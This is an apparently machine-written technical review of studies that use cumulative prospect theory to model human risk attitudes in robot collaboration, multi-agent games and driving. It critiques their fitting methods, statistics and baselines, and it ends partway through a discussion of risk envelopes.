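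CPT's score corresponds to an error of about 0.7 percentage points, such as a prediction of 83.3% when the observed share was 84%. With 50 people, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 points. As in the yellow-light survey, the researchers scored the models on the same answers they had used to fit them, so the observed share would have been a perfect prediction. The statistical test also appears to count sampled parameters instead of people.

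### What it takes to prefer the stable tower

The two towers are so close in value that almost any curvature in the utility function reverses their order. With utility $x^a$, the stable tower is better when $20^a>0.2\times105^a$, which means

$$a<\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5.25}\approx 0.97.$$

An exponent of 0.88 is enough to predict that 84% of people will choose the stable tower, using true probabilities and a rationality coefficient of about 0.85. This model has only one more parameter than the baseline.

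CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median parameters makes the wrong prediction. These parameters include the same exponent, but they raise the weight of a 20% chance to about 0.26, which makes the unstable tower more attractive.

| Scoring rule | Stable tower | Unstable tower |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 20 | 21 |
| Expected utility, exponent 0.88 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| CPT, 1992 medians | 14.0 | 15.7 |
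| CPT, 1992 medians, 20 points as the reference point | 0 | −8.0 |

The feature that distinguishes CPT from expected utility therefore works against the majority's choice. To fit the survey, the researchers had to let the parameters move away from the medians. For instance, if the weighting curve stays the same, the exponent has to fall below about 0.81. CPT's good score is evidence that its parameters are adjustable, but it is little evidence about whether people overweight small probabilities.

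The last row of the table partly supports CPT. If people regard the 20 points as already theirs, the unstable tower becomes a likely loss of 20 points with a small chance of gaining 85, and the stable tower has the higher CPT value under the 1992 medians. Some participants may well have seen it that way. But Kwon and colleagues put the reference point at zero, where there are no losses and loss aversion has no effect.

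Small differences in what people believed or wanted would also explain the result. A participant who thought the unstable tower stood 19% of the time, not 20%, would maximise expected points by building the stable one, and five videos are hardly enough to tell 19% from 20%. A participant who valued seeing a tower stand at more than 1.25 extra points would also choose the stable tower, even with no aversion to risk.

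The survey also can't determine how people would respond to other rewards. Two expected-utility models can both predict 84%, one with an exponent of 0.88 and a rationality coefficient of 0.85, the other with 0.5 and 0.68. If the unstable tower instead paid 200 points at the same odds, the first model would predict that about 0.2% of people build the stable tower, and the second would predict about 75%. CPT contains both models as special cases, so a single percentage barely constrains its predictions for new rewards.

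### Which cup the robot reaches for

In the in-person study, the robot had the cups' locations and sizes and had learned the motions for picking up and stacking them, but it had to predict which cups the person would take. It made this prediction using its model of the person, then planned its own movements around it.

When the robot used the noisily rational model, it reached directly for the closer cup, which suited the unstable tower. If the person wanted that cup too, the two got in each other's way, and the robot had to plan a new movement. When it used the CPT model, it predicted the stable tower and reached for the cup that best helped to build it.

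As with the car waiting to turn, the robot's movement depends on which side of a threshold the prediction falls on. If a wrong guess wastes the same amount of time whichever tower the person is building, the threshold is one half. The robot would then make the same movement at 51% as at 84%, although the two predictions have very different KL scores.

The noisily rational robot may even have considered both towers about equally likely, as it would with the coefficient fitted to the online answers. A small advantage, such as a shorter reach, could then have decided which cup it took. Kwon and colleagues say it wrongly predicted the unstable tower, which matches how it moved but implies more confidence in that prediction than the online fit suggests.

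### Ten people and their towers

Ten members of the Stanford community, aged 20 to 36, took part, and six had worked with the Fetch robot before. Each person had ten practice trials, five with each model, in random order, and learned from experience how often the towers fell. They then built one tower with each version of the robot, and the researchers varied which version came first. The instructions encouraged participants to earn as many points as possible.

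Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, or 15 out of 20 if that percentage covers each person's two final trials. Practice may have influenced these choices independently of risk attitudes. A person who tried the unstable tower five times had about a one in three chance of never seeing it stand, and anyone who only saw it fall would have had good reason to think its odds were worse than 20%.

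The researchers measured how long each tower took and how far the robot's hand travelled. Participants also rated the robots on seven-point scales. The table gives the reported test statistics, with two-sided $p$-values calculated from them.

| Measure | t(9) | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 2.89 | 0.018 |
| Trajectory length | 2.24 | 0.052 |
| How efficient the robot seemed | 3.01 | 0.015 |
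| Which robot people would rather work with | 2.09 | 0.066 |

All four results favour the CPT robot. The unit of analysis in these tests is the person, unlike in the online study's test. The time saved was also fairly large relative to how much it varied between people, since a $t$ of 2.89 with ten pairs means the average difference was about 0.9 standard deviations.

The result for trajectory length is weaker than Kwon and colleagues suggest. They report it as significant at $p<0.05$, but their $t$ is below the 2.26 required for a two-sided test with nine degrees of freedom. The result would be significant in a one-sided test, and the hypothesis was directional. But the $p<0.07$ they report for preference matches a two-sided test, since a one-sided test would have given about 0.03.

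The study also uses trajectory length as a proxy for safety, because the robot travelled further when it got in the person's way and had to replan. Trajectory length is a reasonable indicator of interference, but it doesn't measure contact, speed or the distance between the robot and the person's hand. A robot that made a wide detour around someone's arm would score worse than one that passed close to it. Replanning adds both time and distance, so the time and length measures partly reflect the same event. A count of the clashes would have been easier to interpret.

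Four other scales favoured the CPT robot without reaching significance, though with ten people a real difference could easily go undetected. Participants rated how enjoyable the interaction was, how well the robot understood human behaviour, how accurately it predicted which cups they would stack, and which of the two robots anticipated them better. The last two ratings are the closest to what the model was supposed to improve. Some participants did notice a problem with the noisily rational robot, and one commented that it had tried to take the cup they wanted. The Stanford AI Lab's summary lists both the CPT robot's perceived efficiency and the preference for it as findings, although Kwon and colleagues call the preference marginal.

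### A robot that only counts

The study shows that a robot collaborates better when it predicts the right tower more often. CPT is one way to get that prediction, but a much simpler robot could have made the same one. A robot that stored the survey result that 84% of people choose the stable tower would have predicted the stable tower for everyone and reached for the same cup as the CPT robot. If the robot's model doesn't affect which tower people build, both robots would have been right in about 75% of trials and the noisily rational robot in about 25%.

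The gain in efficiency should then be the same too. If every wrong guess causes the same delay, a robot that is wrong in 25% of trials saves, on average, half of that delay per trial compared with one that is wrong in 75%. A robot that picked a tower at random would achieve half of that saving. The noisily rational robot was therefore a weak baseline in this task, because the researchers had chosen rewards that made it favor the wrong tower.

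The robot could also have counted each participant's own choices in the ten practice trials to learn what that person usually did. At least some participants built the unstable tower, and the CPT robot's prediction was presumably wrong on those trials. If someone builds the stable tower three times out of four and each trial is independent, a majority count over five trials picks the stable tower about 90% of the time. Counting all ten trials would also have had a good chance of identifying anyone who regularly gambled on the unstable tower.

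A theory of choice should have an advantage over counting when the situation changes. If the unstable tower were worth 200 points instead, counting would still give 84%, while CPT could give a new prediction. Neither cup-stacking study tested this, because neither changed the rewards or the odds between fitting and testing. A theory could also help a robot that has no data on the task, but CPT would not have helped here. With the 1992 medians and a reference point of zero, the robot would have predicted the unstable tower, as the baseline did.

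### Relaxing or pushing back

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with people who hold on to the robot. Ten people had to move the robot's handle to a target 25 centimetres away within half a second. On each trial, the robot either helped by moving towards the target or disturbed the movement by pushing to the left. A screen showed the probability of a disturbance, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% and stayed the same for a block of trials. Before each start signal, people could relax and let the robot help, or press to the right to compensate for a possible push.

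Five people nearly always compensated, however likely a disturbance was, while the other five compensated more often as the likelihood rose. Lin and colleagues fitted CPT to each person's choices and compared it with logistic regression, a standard statistical curve that relates a probability to another number. The two fits looked similar. The CPT parameters were unstable. Different starting values led to quite different weighting curves, so the researchers don't claim that CPT is the best model for the task.

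The comparison says more about probability weighting than it first appears to. Lin and colleagues give success a value of 1 and failure a value of $-1$, and subtract an effort cost $C$ when the person compensates. At disturbance probability $p$, compensating is worth $1-C$ and relaxing is worth $1-2p$ on average. A noisily rational person with coefficient $\theta$ therefore compensates with probability

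$$P(\text{compensate})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\theta\,(2p-C)\right)}.$$

This is a logistic regression with slope $2\theta$ and intercept $-\theta C$. For the five people who responded to the odds, logistic regression is therefore the noisily rational model with a fitted effort cost. If CPT fits them no better, its weighting curve adds little, even though the researchers compared the models on the same choices they used to fit them.

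Lin and colleagues nevertheless take these data as a sign that people underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones. At a 10% chance of disturbance, the people who responded to the odds typically compensated in fewer than 10% of trials, and at 90% more than half of them compensated in more than 90% of trials. But how often people compensate does not measure how likely they think a disturbance is. With an effort cost of 1.2, a person who knows the odds and maximises expected reward should never compensate when the chance of disturbance is below 60% and should always compensate when it is above. The distortion the researchers infer is also the opposite of CPT's usual weighting curve.

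For the five people who nearly always compensated, the fitted effort cost fell to the lowest value the researchers allowed. One participant said afterwards that they trusted themselves more than the robot, and another said they only cared about succeeding. These explanations concern beliefs and goals more than attitudes to risk. A robot that just counted how often each person compensated would predict such people almost perfectly after a few trials. Lin and colleagues did not have the robot plan with either model, so they did not test whether CPT would make it a better partner.

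### When the robot has the wrong model

Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang had people play with robots whose plans depended on a risk-sensitive model. Their short paper is in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and one for risk-seeking partners, using CPT to value the possible results of each action. The training covered a range of CPT parameters and needed no data from people. The analysis included 38 participants, who each played seven games in which the team had to pursue a target and could take risks. The robot's policy either matched the participant's attitude to risk or assumed the opposite.

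With the wrong policy, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer. They also took more risks when the person was risk-averse and fewer when the person was risk-seeking. Participants rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. The short paper gives no effect sizes for these differences.

To know which policy was wrong, the researchers had to give participants an attitude to risk. They told some people that a large penalty was likely and others that a small penalty was unlikely, and excluded eight people who didn't respond as intended. This manipulation changes what people believe about the game, so someone who maximised expected reward would also play more cautiously after hearing that a large penalty was likely. The experiment therefore shows the harm of misjudging how cautious a partner will be, whatever makes them cautious. It compared CPT policies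 only with each other, so it doesn't show that the correct CPT policy beats one based on expected reward.

The result matters for the cup-stacking robot because a population model can be wrong about an individual. A robot that predicts everyone will avoid risk will get in the way of people who prefer to take risks.

Other work assumes that people are risk-sensitive and studies what a robot gains by accounting for this. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. The robot learns a reward function from people's preferences between uncertain outcomes. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, learners that assumed CPT had substantially lower regret (the loss from acting on the inferred reward) than learners that assumed expected utility.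 This comparison measures the effect of the wrong assumption when users are risk-sensitive, not how risk-sensitive actual users are.

Predicting a person's caution also doesn't settle whether the robot should accommodate it or correct it. Kwon and colleagues' robot helps people build the tower they want, even though the other tower earns slightly more on average. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), by contrast, the robot uses its knowledge of the person's risk aversion to remove the bias and make choices with a higher expected reward. With the cups, that would mean steering people towards a tower that falls four times out of five because it earns one more point on average, and most of the participants would presumably have objected.

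A robot may not know a new partner's attitude to risk. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that infers this attitude during the interaction. In simulations, it coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner.

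## Two agents who must anticipate each other

The unstable cup tower fell 80% of the time, whatever the person or the robot expected. But when a driver pulls out in front of another car, the risk depends on whether the other driver gives way, and that driver is also guessing whether the first one will pull out. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) combines CPT with a theory of how far people follow such chains of guesses.

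A Markov game extends reinforcement learning to several agents, whose joint actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. The classical solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is usually computationally hard to find. It also assumes that each agent reasons endlessly about what the others expect, which people surely don't do.

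### Reasoning a few steps deep

Level-k reasoning assumes that agents anticipate each other only to a finite depth. A level-0 agent doesn't think strategically. A level-1 agent chooses its best response to an opponent it assumes is level 0, a level-2 agent responds to an assumed level-1 opponent, and so on. Tian and colleagues use the "quantal" version, in which each response is noisily rational.

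They chose this model because Wright and Leyton-Brown had found that it predicts people's choices well in games where both players move once, at the same time. They stop at level 2, citing evidence that most people reason no further. Their own agents move many times and can watch each other, but never revise their assumptions about how the other one thinks. A person who expected someone to step aside, but saw them keep coming, would probably revise that assumption.

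An invented example shows what CPT adds. Two people reach a doorway together. Waiting earns 2 points. Going earns 3 points if the other person waits, and 1 point if both go and collide. In the equilibria without randomness, one person goes and the other waits, but equilibrium analysis alone doesn't determine who goes. Level-k reasoning gives a prediction once a level-0 policy is specified. In Tian and colleagues' version, a level-0 agent is a follower that sees what the other agent is about to do and chooses based on its own immediate reward. With a rationality coefficient of 3, a level-0 person who sees the other going waits 95% of the time.

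The table compares expected reward with a CPT model that changes only the probabilities, using $\gamma=0.5$, the value in Tian and colleagues' simulations.

| | Expected reward | With probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 person goes | 94% | 75% |
| Level-2 person goes | 7% | 20% |
| Two level-1 people collide | 88% | 57% |
| Two level-2 people collide | 0.5% | 4% |
| A level-1 and a level-2 person collide | 6% | 15% |

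The level-1 person becomes more cautious because the weighting curve turns a 95% chance that the other will wait into a weight of 0.68. The level-2 person becomes bolder, mostly because they expect a level-1 opponent to wait 25% of the time instead of 6%. This change alone would make the level-2 person go 18% of the time, and overweighting the 25% adds another 2 percentage points. One person's attitude to risk therefore changes the other's behaviour by changing what the other expects. This did not happen when people chose between towers.

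### Value iteration with CPT

To handle a longer game, Tian and colleagues put CPT inside value iteration. With $d$ for the discount factor, the value of state $s$ to an agent is

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \sum_{b}\rho(b)\,\bigl(R(s,a,b)+d\,V(s')\bigr)^{\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the other agent's action, $\rho(b)$ is its decision weight and $s'$ is the state that follows. The agents' moves always succeed, so the only uncertainty is about what the other agent will do. The algorithm first computes the level-1 policies, then uses them as the opponents' behaviour when it computes the level-2 policies. Kwon and colleagues' maze model applied CPT only to the present move and calculated all later values as averages. Here the later moves are sensitive to risk as well.

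The calculation converges if each round shrinks the errors from the previous one. The slope of $x^{\alpha}$ is infinite at zero, so a tiny error there could grow, but the slope is at most $\alpha$ when $x$ is at least 1. Tian and colleagues therefore prove convergence for rewards of at least 1. Ratliff and Mazumdar had the same infinite slope in their learning rule and shifted the curve instead.

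The requirement removes half of prospect theory. Tian and colleagues set the reference point at zero, so every outcome is a gain, and loss aversion and the curves for losses have no effect. In their simulations, even a collision counts as a small gain because it earns 1 point.

Adding the same amount to every reward would not affect the choices of agents who maximise expected reward in an endless game, but it can affect the choices of agents who follow CPT. *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024) lists translation invariance among the properties that CPT lacks. Moving all the rewards above zero therefore changes the kind of person being modelled. This model cannot represent someone who regards a collision as a loss and weighs it about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

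For the inverse problem, Tian and colleagues also need a limit on the largest reward. When the smallest reward is 1, this condition becomes $R_{\max}\,\alpha\,d<1$. With $\alpha=0.7$, as in the simulations, and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reward for a single step would have to be below about 1.59. Colliding would then earn more than 63% of that largest reward.

The formula applies the exponent again at every step, so the exponent affects how much the agent values future rewards as well as how it treats risk. Take an agent that receives 1.5 points per step forever, with no uncertainty. For $\alpha=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a little extra reward three steps away counts for 73% of the same reward now. For $\alpha=0.7$, it counts for about 8%, which makes the supposedly risk-sensitive agent extremely short-sighted.

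A lower $\alpha$ also makes the agent's choices noisier. An agent with a rationality coefficient of 1, which Tian and colleagues use, that chooses between 1.5 and 1.1 points per step for ever picks the better option 98% of the time with $\alpha=1$, but only 58% of the time with $\alpha=0.7$. The choice still involves no risk, and the drop occurs only because the exponent compresses the difference between the two values.

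### Two agents leaving a room

Tian and colleagues tested the model on two simulated agents that must leave a room by different doors without hitting obstacles or each other. The agents act simultaneously, and each can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. A run succeeds if both get out without a collision or deadlock. For each combination of levels, the researchers ran 100 simulations from random starting positions, once with risk-neutral agents and once with CPT agents.

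Among risk-neutral agents, two level-1 agents did worst because each expected the other to yield. Two level-2 agents lost time waiting for each other. A level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did best because the level-2 agent correctly predicted what the level-1 agent would do. CPT raised the success rate considerably for two level-1 agents and lowered it for the other two pairings, the same pattern as in the doorway.

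Tian and colleagues attribute this to the weighting curve, which makes level-1 agents underestimate the chance that the other yields and level-2 agents overestimate it. The doorway example suggests that this explanation could work, but also that a level-2 agent's boldness comes more from having a cautious opponent than from the curve. However, the researchers also changed $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.7, so the CPT agents probably looked less far ahead and chose more randomly too. A run with the weighting curve and $\alpha=1$ would have isolated the curve's effect.

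Such biases can help or hurt a pair, depending on the game and on how deeply the two agents reason. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021) also combines CPT with level-k reasoning in a theoretical model, and finds that a bias towards optimism makes coordination between self-interested agents more common. In Tian and colleagues' room scenario, however, overestimating the chance that the other agent would yield led to collisions.

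### Inferring rewards, depth and weighting together

The inverse problem starts from recorded paths of two agents. The observer wants to know what rewards each agent was pursuing, how it weighted probabilities and how many steps deep it reasoned. Reasoning depth is a whole number and the other unknowns vary continuously, which makes a direct search for the best combination infeasible. Tian and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each level and update it with Bayes' rule after every action:

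$$P(k\mid a,s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,P(k)}{\sum_{k'}\pi_{k'}(a\mid s)\,P(k')},$$

where $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a level-$k$ agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. At the start, all levels are equally likely.

In the doorway example, seeing someone go once raises the probability that they are level 1 from 50% to 93% if the observer assumes that people maximise expected reward, but only to 79% if the observer assumes the weighting curve. The estimate of depth depends on the estimate of weighting, so the observer has to estimate both together.

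In each round, the algorithm uses its current guesses for the rewards and the weighting parameter to compute the policies of both levels and the probability of each level. It then calculates how a small change in each guess would affect the likelihood of the observed paths, and adjusts the guesses to raise that likelihood. This calculation requires differentiating the maximum in the value formula, but the maximum has corners where no derivative exists, so Tian and colleagues replace it with the smooth approximation $\left(\sum_i x_i^{\kappa}\right)^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa=100$ and five possible moves, this overstates the maximum by at most 1.6%. The search can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

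The demonstrators were simulated agents, programmed with the same model that the algorithm assumes. Tian and colleagues generated 100 paired paths by agents of mixed reasoning levels. They estimated 25 reward values for each agent and the weighting parameter, but not $\alpha$. The algorithm identified the reasoning level correctly in 86% of demonstrations for one agent and 92% for the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two levels.

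The estimated rewards had an average correlation of 0.879 with the true ones, compared with 0.538 for the baseline, a risk-neutral maximum-entropy method. When the researchers compared only the ranking of the rewards, their method scored 0.794. They report 0.371 for the baseline, but its scores for the two agents, 0.529 and 0.471, average 0.500.

Much of this advantage may not come from modeling risk. The baseline leaves out level-k reasoning as well as CPT, and it assumes that each agent knew the other's actual path in advance. An agent with that knowledge faces no risk, so its attitude to risk could not affect its choices. Comparison with a level-k model of risk-neutral agents would have shown what CPT contributed. The algorithm also had the right model of its demonstrators, so the experiment tested whether the method works when its assumptions hold, much like Ratliff and Mazumdar's test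 with simulated passengers. Tian and colleagues planned to apply the method to recordings of human drivers next.

### Merging at a roundabout

Two of the same researchers had already fitted a simpler CPT model to real traffic. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) used 67 encounters at one roundabout entrance, taken from the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic. In each encounter, one driver wanted to enter while another car was already going round. The entrance had no stop sign, so the entering driver could pass in front of the other car or yield.

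If the driver yields, the outcome is certain. If the driver tries to pass, the other car gives way with probability $p$, and otherwise the driver has to brake. In standard CPT, with the reference point at zero and all utilities positive, the two options are worth

$$V(\text{pass})=w(p)\,u_{\text{free}}^{\alpha}+\bigl(1-w(p)\bigr)\,u_{\text{brake}}^{\alpha},\qquad V(\text{yield})=u_{\text{yield}}^{\alpha},$$

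where $u_{\text{free}}$, $u_{\text{brake}}$ and $u_{\text{yield}}$ are the utilities of passing freely, having to brake and yielding. Sun and colleagues also put the reference point at zero, so having to brake in front of an oncoming car is another small gain, and loss aversion drops out here too.

Sun and colleagues fit the model in three stages. They first use ordinary IRL to learn how much drivers care about speed, acceleration, smoothness and distance from the other car. They use only stretches of driving in which the driver was not choosing between passing and yielding, so that the choice doesn't influence these weights. They then use the weights to compute the best trajectory for each of the three outcomes, and compute the utilities from those trajectories. Last, they put the values of passing and yielding into the exponential formula and find the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ that best explain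 which drivers passed.

The probability that the other car gives way comes from a formula the researchers assumed. For each car, they divide the distance to the point where the paths cross by the car's current speed. If the entering car would get there $g$ seconds before the other one, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

A lead of three seconds gives 95%, and a tie gives 50%.

Sun and colleagues compared the CPT model with two others. One uses the formula above as the probability that the entering car passes. The other is a small neural network that takes one second of both cars' movements as input.

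| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Arrival times only | 81.82% |
| Neural network, tested on new encounters | 65% |
| Neural network, tested on shuffled one-second clips | 97% |
| CPT | 95.45% |

The network's 97% is weak evidence of how well it predicts new encounters, because the researchers cut the 67 encounters into 2,680 overlapping clips, about 40 per encounter, and shuffled them before setting some aside for testing. Nearly every test clip would then have had close neighbours from the same encounter in the training data. When the researchers tested the network on encounters entirely absent from the training data, it did worse than the arrival-time rule, which needs no training. Sun and colleagues don't say how they divided the data for the CPT model, so they may have measured its 95.45% on new encounters or on the ones they used to fit it. The CPT model has so few parameters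 that the difference between the two scores may be small, but it matters for the claim that CPT matches the network using much less data.

The percentages equal 21 out of 22 for CPT and 18 out of 22 for the arrival-time rule, so the test set must have held 22, 44 or 66 cases, unless it was much larger than the number of encounters. With 22 cases, CPT would have been right three more times than the arrival-time rule, which could easily happen by chance. The difference would be at most nine, with 66 cases, and that would be fairly convincing.

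Even a reliable improvement over the arrival-time rule would not be evidence for CPT, because the CPT model also takes into account what drivers care about and how hard they would have to brake, and the rule includes neither. Sun and colleagues did not report a comparison with $\alpha=\gamma=1$, which would have kept this information and removed the prospect theory. Their fitted $\alpha$ is 0.98, so the value curve is almost straight, and any benefit from CPT has to come from the weighting curve, with $\gamma=0.67$.

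That curve gives the 95% chance of getting through with a three-second lead a weight of about 0.84. Sun and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, as people do in laboratory gambles. But the 95% comes from an assumed formula, not a measurement. If drivers with a three-second lead actually get through 84% of the time, the fitted curve describes accurate beliefs and only the formula is wrong. Cars already in a roundabout usually have priority, so they may well give way less often than the formula implies.

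The formula for passing, as Sun and colleagues print it, also has its probabilities swapped. It attaches $w(p)$ to the outcome in which the driver has to brake and the remaining weight to passing freely, so with $\gamma=1$ it gives the wrong expected utility. This is probably a misprint, since the formula implies that a driver finds passing more attractive the less likely the other car is to give way. If Sun and colleagues did fit the model this way, though, $\gamma$ doesn't have the meaning they give it.

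### Learning a partner's attitude

Sun and colleagues fitted one weighting curve to all the drivers, but a robot that works with one person at a time would benefit more from an estimate of that person's attitude to risk. The agent in Smith and Zhang's Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind tries to learn this attitude during play. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.

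The agent first needs to know how partners with different attitudes would act. Their workshop paper on robots with the wrong model, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, describes how they compute this. They start from Q-learning but replace the single observed outcome with all the outcomes that could have followed. If an action has reward $r$ and leads to state $s_i'$ with probability $p_i$, the update is

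$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left(\rho_{\text{CPT}}\bigl\{r+d\,V(s_i'),\,p_i\bigr\}-Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho_{\text{CPT}}$ is the CPT value of the whole set of possibilities. Shen and colleagues passed each surprise through a curve as it happened, which gave their learners a weighting pattern different from prospect theory's. Here the model applies CPT's own weights directly, but it has to know the probabilities to do so. Level-k reasoning with noisy responses supplies the joint behaviour of the two players.

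Once the agent has a policy for each type of partner, it can treat the type as a hidden quantity, as Tian and colleagues' observer treats reasoning depth, and update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Suppose risk-averse partners take a shortcut past a hazard 20% of the time, risk-seeking partners take it 70% of the time, and the robot initially considers both types equally likely. It then expects the partner to take the shortcut with probability 45%. After the partner takes it once, the robot assigns 78% probability to the risk-seeking type and 59% to the partner taking the shortcut next time. If the robot does best by covering the exit the partner is more likely to use, it changes its plan after that one observation.

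The robot can use its belief about the partner's attitude to risk to predict behavior at a different hazard, which it can't do with a count of past choices. But if the belief is wrong, those predictions may be wrong too. For example, if the partner took the shortcut because the long way round is tiring, the robot will expect the partner to be bold at the next hazard, where the partner may be careful.

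In Smith and Zhang's simulations, teams performed significantly better and coordinated significantly more fluently than when the agent assumed a rational partner. Their behaviour was also more predictable and better matched the partner's risk preferences. As in Tian and colleagues' experiment, the researchers programmed the partners to have CPT preferences. The agent therefore only had to identify which CPT preferences its partner had, which is easier than modelling a new human partner, whose preferences might not follow CPT.

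The companion study paired 38 people, as well as simulated partners, with robots that assumed the right or the wrong attitude. Assuming the wrong attitude lowered team performance with both. The researchers knew exactly what the simulated partners expected of the robot, so they could also measure how much its actions surprised those partners, which is impossible with people. The actions were more surprising when the robot assumed the wrong attitude.

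Only the survey of participants measures trust directly in that study. The researchers also treat longer games as a sign of extra effort, and a partner who became harder to predict as a sign of lower dependability, and argue that people use such cues to decide how far to trust a robot. That is plausible, but a game can also run longer because it was played worse. Smith and Zhang suggest that a robot should plan for the possibility that its estimate is wrong. The Bayesian robot at the shortcut does this to some extent, since it still gives the cautious type a 22% probability after the first bold move. A robot that committed to the more likely type would act like the mismatched robots in the study whenever its first impression was misleading.

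### What each study infers, and from whom

| Study | What the model infers | Whose behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Rewards, probability weighting and reasoning depth | Simulated agents |
| Sun and colleagues | Rewards, then one value curve and one weighting curve for everyone | Drivers in 67 recorded encounters |
| Smith and Zhang, Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind | One partner's attitude to risk, during play | Simulated partners |
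| Smith and Zhang, study of wrong attitudes | Nothing, because the researchers set the robot's assumption | 38 people, and simulated partners |

Only Sun and colleagues fitted CPT to human choices, and their drivers were not interacting with a robot. Each encounter contains one decision to pass or yield, which is too little data to estimate an individual's attitude to risk. The models that estimate individual attitudes learned from simulated agents, which could produce as many demonstrations as the researchers wanted. Smith and Zhang's 38 participants come closest to providing enough data from real people, since each played seven games containing several risky choices. Testing a robot that starts those games with no assumption about its partner's caution, and has to infer it, could show whether seven games are enough.

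## Telling risk attitude apart from rewards, beliefs and limited planning

A robot might need only seven games to learn that its partner avoids a shortcut, but those games may not show why. The partner may dislike risk, mind an accident more than the game's points reflect, overestimate the chance of an accident, or consider only the effort at the start of the shortcut and not what comes after. A risk-sensitive model can fit each of these partners better than a model that maximises expected points, so a better fit doesn't show that the fitted parameters measure risk attitude.

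### Four explanations for one detour

Suppose a warehouse worker can move a load by a short way or a long way. The short way begins with a heavy gate, which costs 2 points of effort, and then has a 5% chance of a spill that costs 20 points. The long way ends with a ramp that costs 4 points. The short way costs 3 points on average, so a worker who minimised expected cost would take it. This worker usually takes the long way, and there are at least four possible reasons:

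- Risk aversion: the worker judges each route by its CVaR over the worst quarter of cases. Spills make up a fifth of that quarter, so the short way scores $2+0.2\times20=6$.
- A private cost: a spill also embarrasses the worker, which is as bad as losing another 60 points. The short way scores $2+0.05\times80=6$.
- A wrong probability: the worker thinks that the chance of a spill is 20%. The short way scores $2+0.2\times20=6$.
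- Short-sighted planning: the worker considers only the start of each route, where the short way costs 2 and the long way costs nothing.

In all four cases the long way is better by 2 points. The exponential formula depends only on this difference, so with a rationality coefficient of 1 all four models predict that the worker takes the long way 88% of the time. Neither more observations of the same choice nor a held-out test on trips of the same kind can tell the models apart.

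Changing the situation does separate them. The table shows how many points worse the short way seems to the worker than the long way. A positive number means the worker will usually take the long way.

| Explanation | Now | A spill costs 5 points | The worker learns the true odds | Spills are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Private cost | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | −2 |
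| Wrong probability | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Short-sighted planning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These changes work only for these particular alternatives. If the private cost were three times the points lost, instead of a fixed 60, the worker with that cost would match the risk-averse one in every column. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a spill whose chance is above one in four. With a 50% chance of losing 1.5 points, the worst quarter of outcomes consists entirely of spills, so the short way scores 3.5 for the risk-averse worker and 5 for the other. Only the risk-averse worker would now take it.

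### What an unknown reward hides

In a one-step choice, a noisily rational person with utility function $u$ scores each action by $\sum_k p_k\,u(r_k)$, where outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$ and reward $r_k$. The choices depend on $u$ and $r_k$ only through the values $U_k=u(r_k)$. An observer who doesn't know the rewards can therefore pick a different increasing curve $v$ that covers the same range, set the rewards to $v^{-1}(U_k)$, and predict the same choices.

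A person choosing between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130 dollars might value 100, 130 and 0 dollars at 10, 11.4 and 0. An observer can treat these values as square roots of the dollar amounts, in which case the person is risk-averse, or as the person's rewards, in which case the person is risk-neutral. The square root's curvature indicates risk aversion only if the observer assumes that dollars are the reward.

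Longer tasks don't necessarily help separate risk attitude from rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that a person who applies a curve to the reward at each step behaves exactly like someone with different rewards and no curve. The observer can learn more if the curve applies to the total, because rewards add up before the person evaluates them. For example, seeing how someone values one box of parts and two identical boxes would reveal some of the curvature, if the second box is as useful as the first.

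Probability weighting is harder to confuse with an unknown reward. Under expected utility with the exponential formula, the log odds of choosing one action over another are linear in the probability of a spill, whatever the rewards and the curve $u$. A bend in that line would be evidence that the person doesn't use the stated probabilities as they are, but it wouldn't show whether they distort those probabilities or don't believe them.

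A risk envelope has the same problem. If it contains a single distribution $q$, the assessed risk $\rho(Z)$ of an uncertain cost $Z$ is just its expected value under $q$, which is also how a risk-neutral person who believes $q$ would assess it. To find out whether the envelope contains more, an experimenter can reverse the costs. The maximum of $-Z$ over the envelope is minus the minimum of $Z$, so

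$$\rho(Z)+\rho(-Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_q[Z]-\min_{q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

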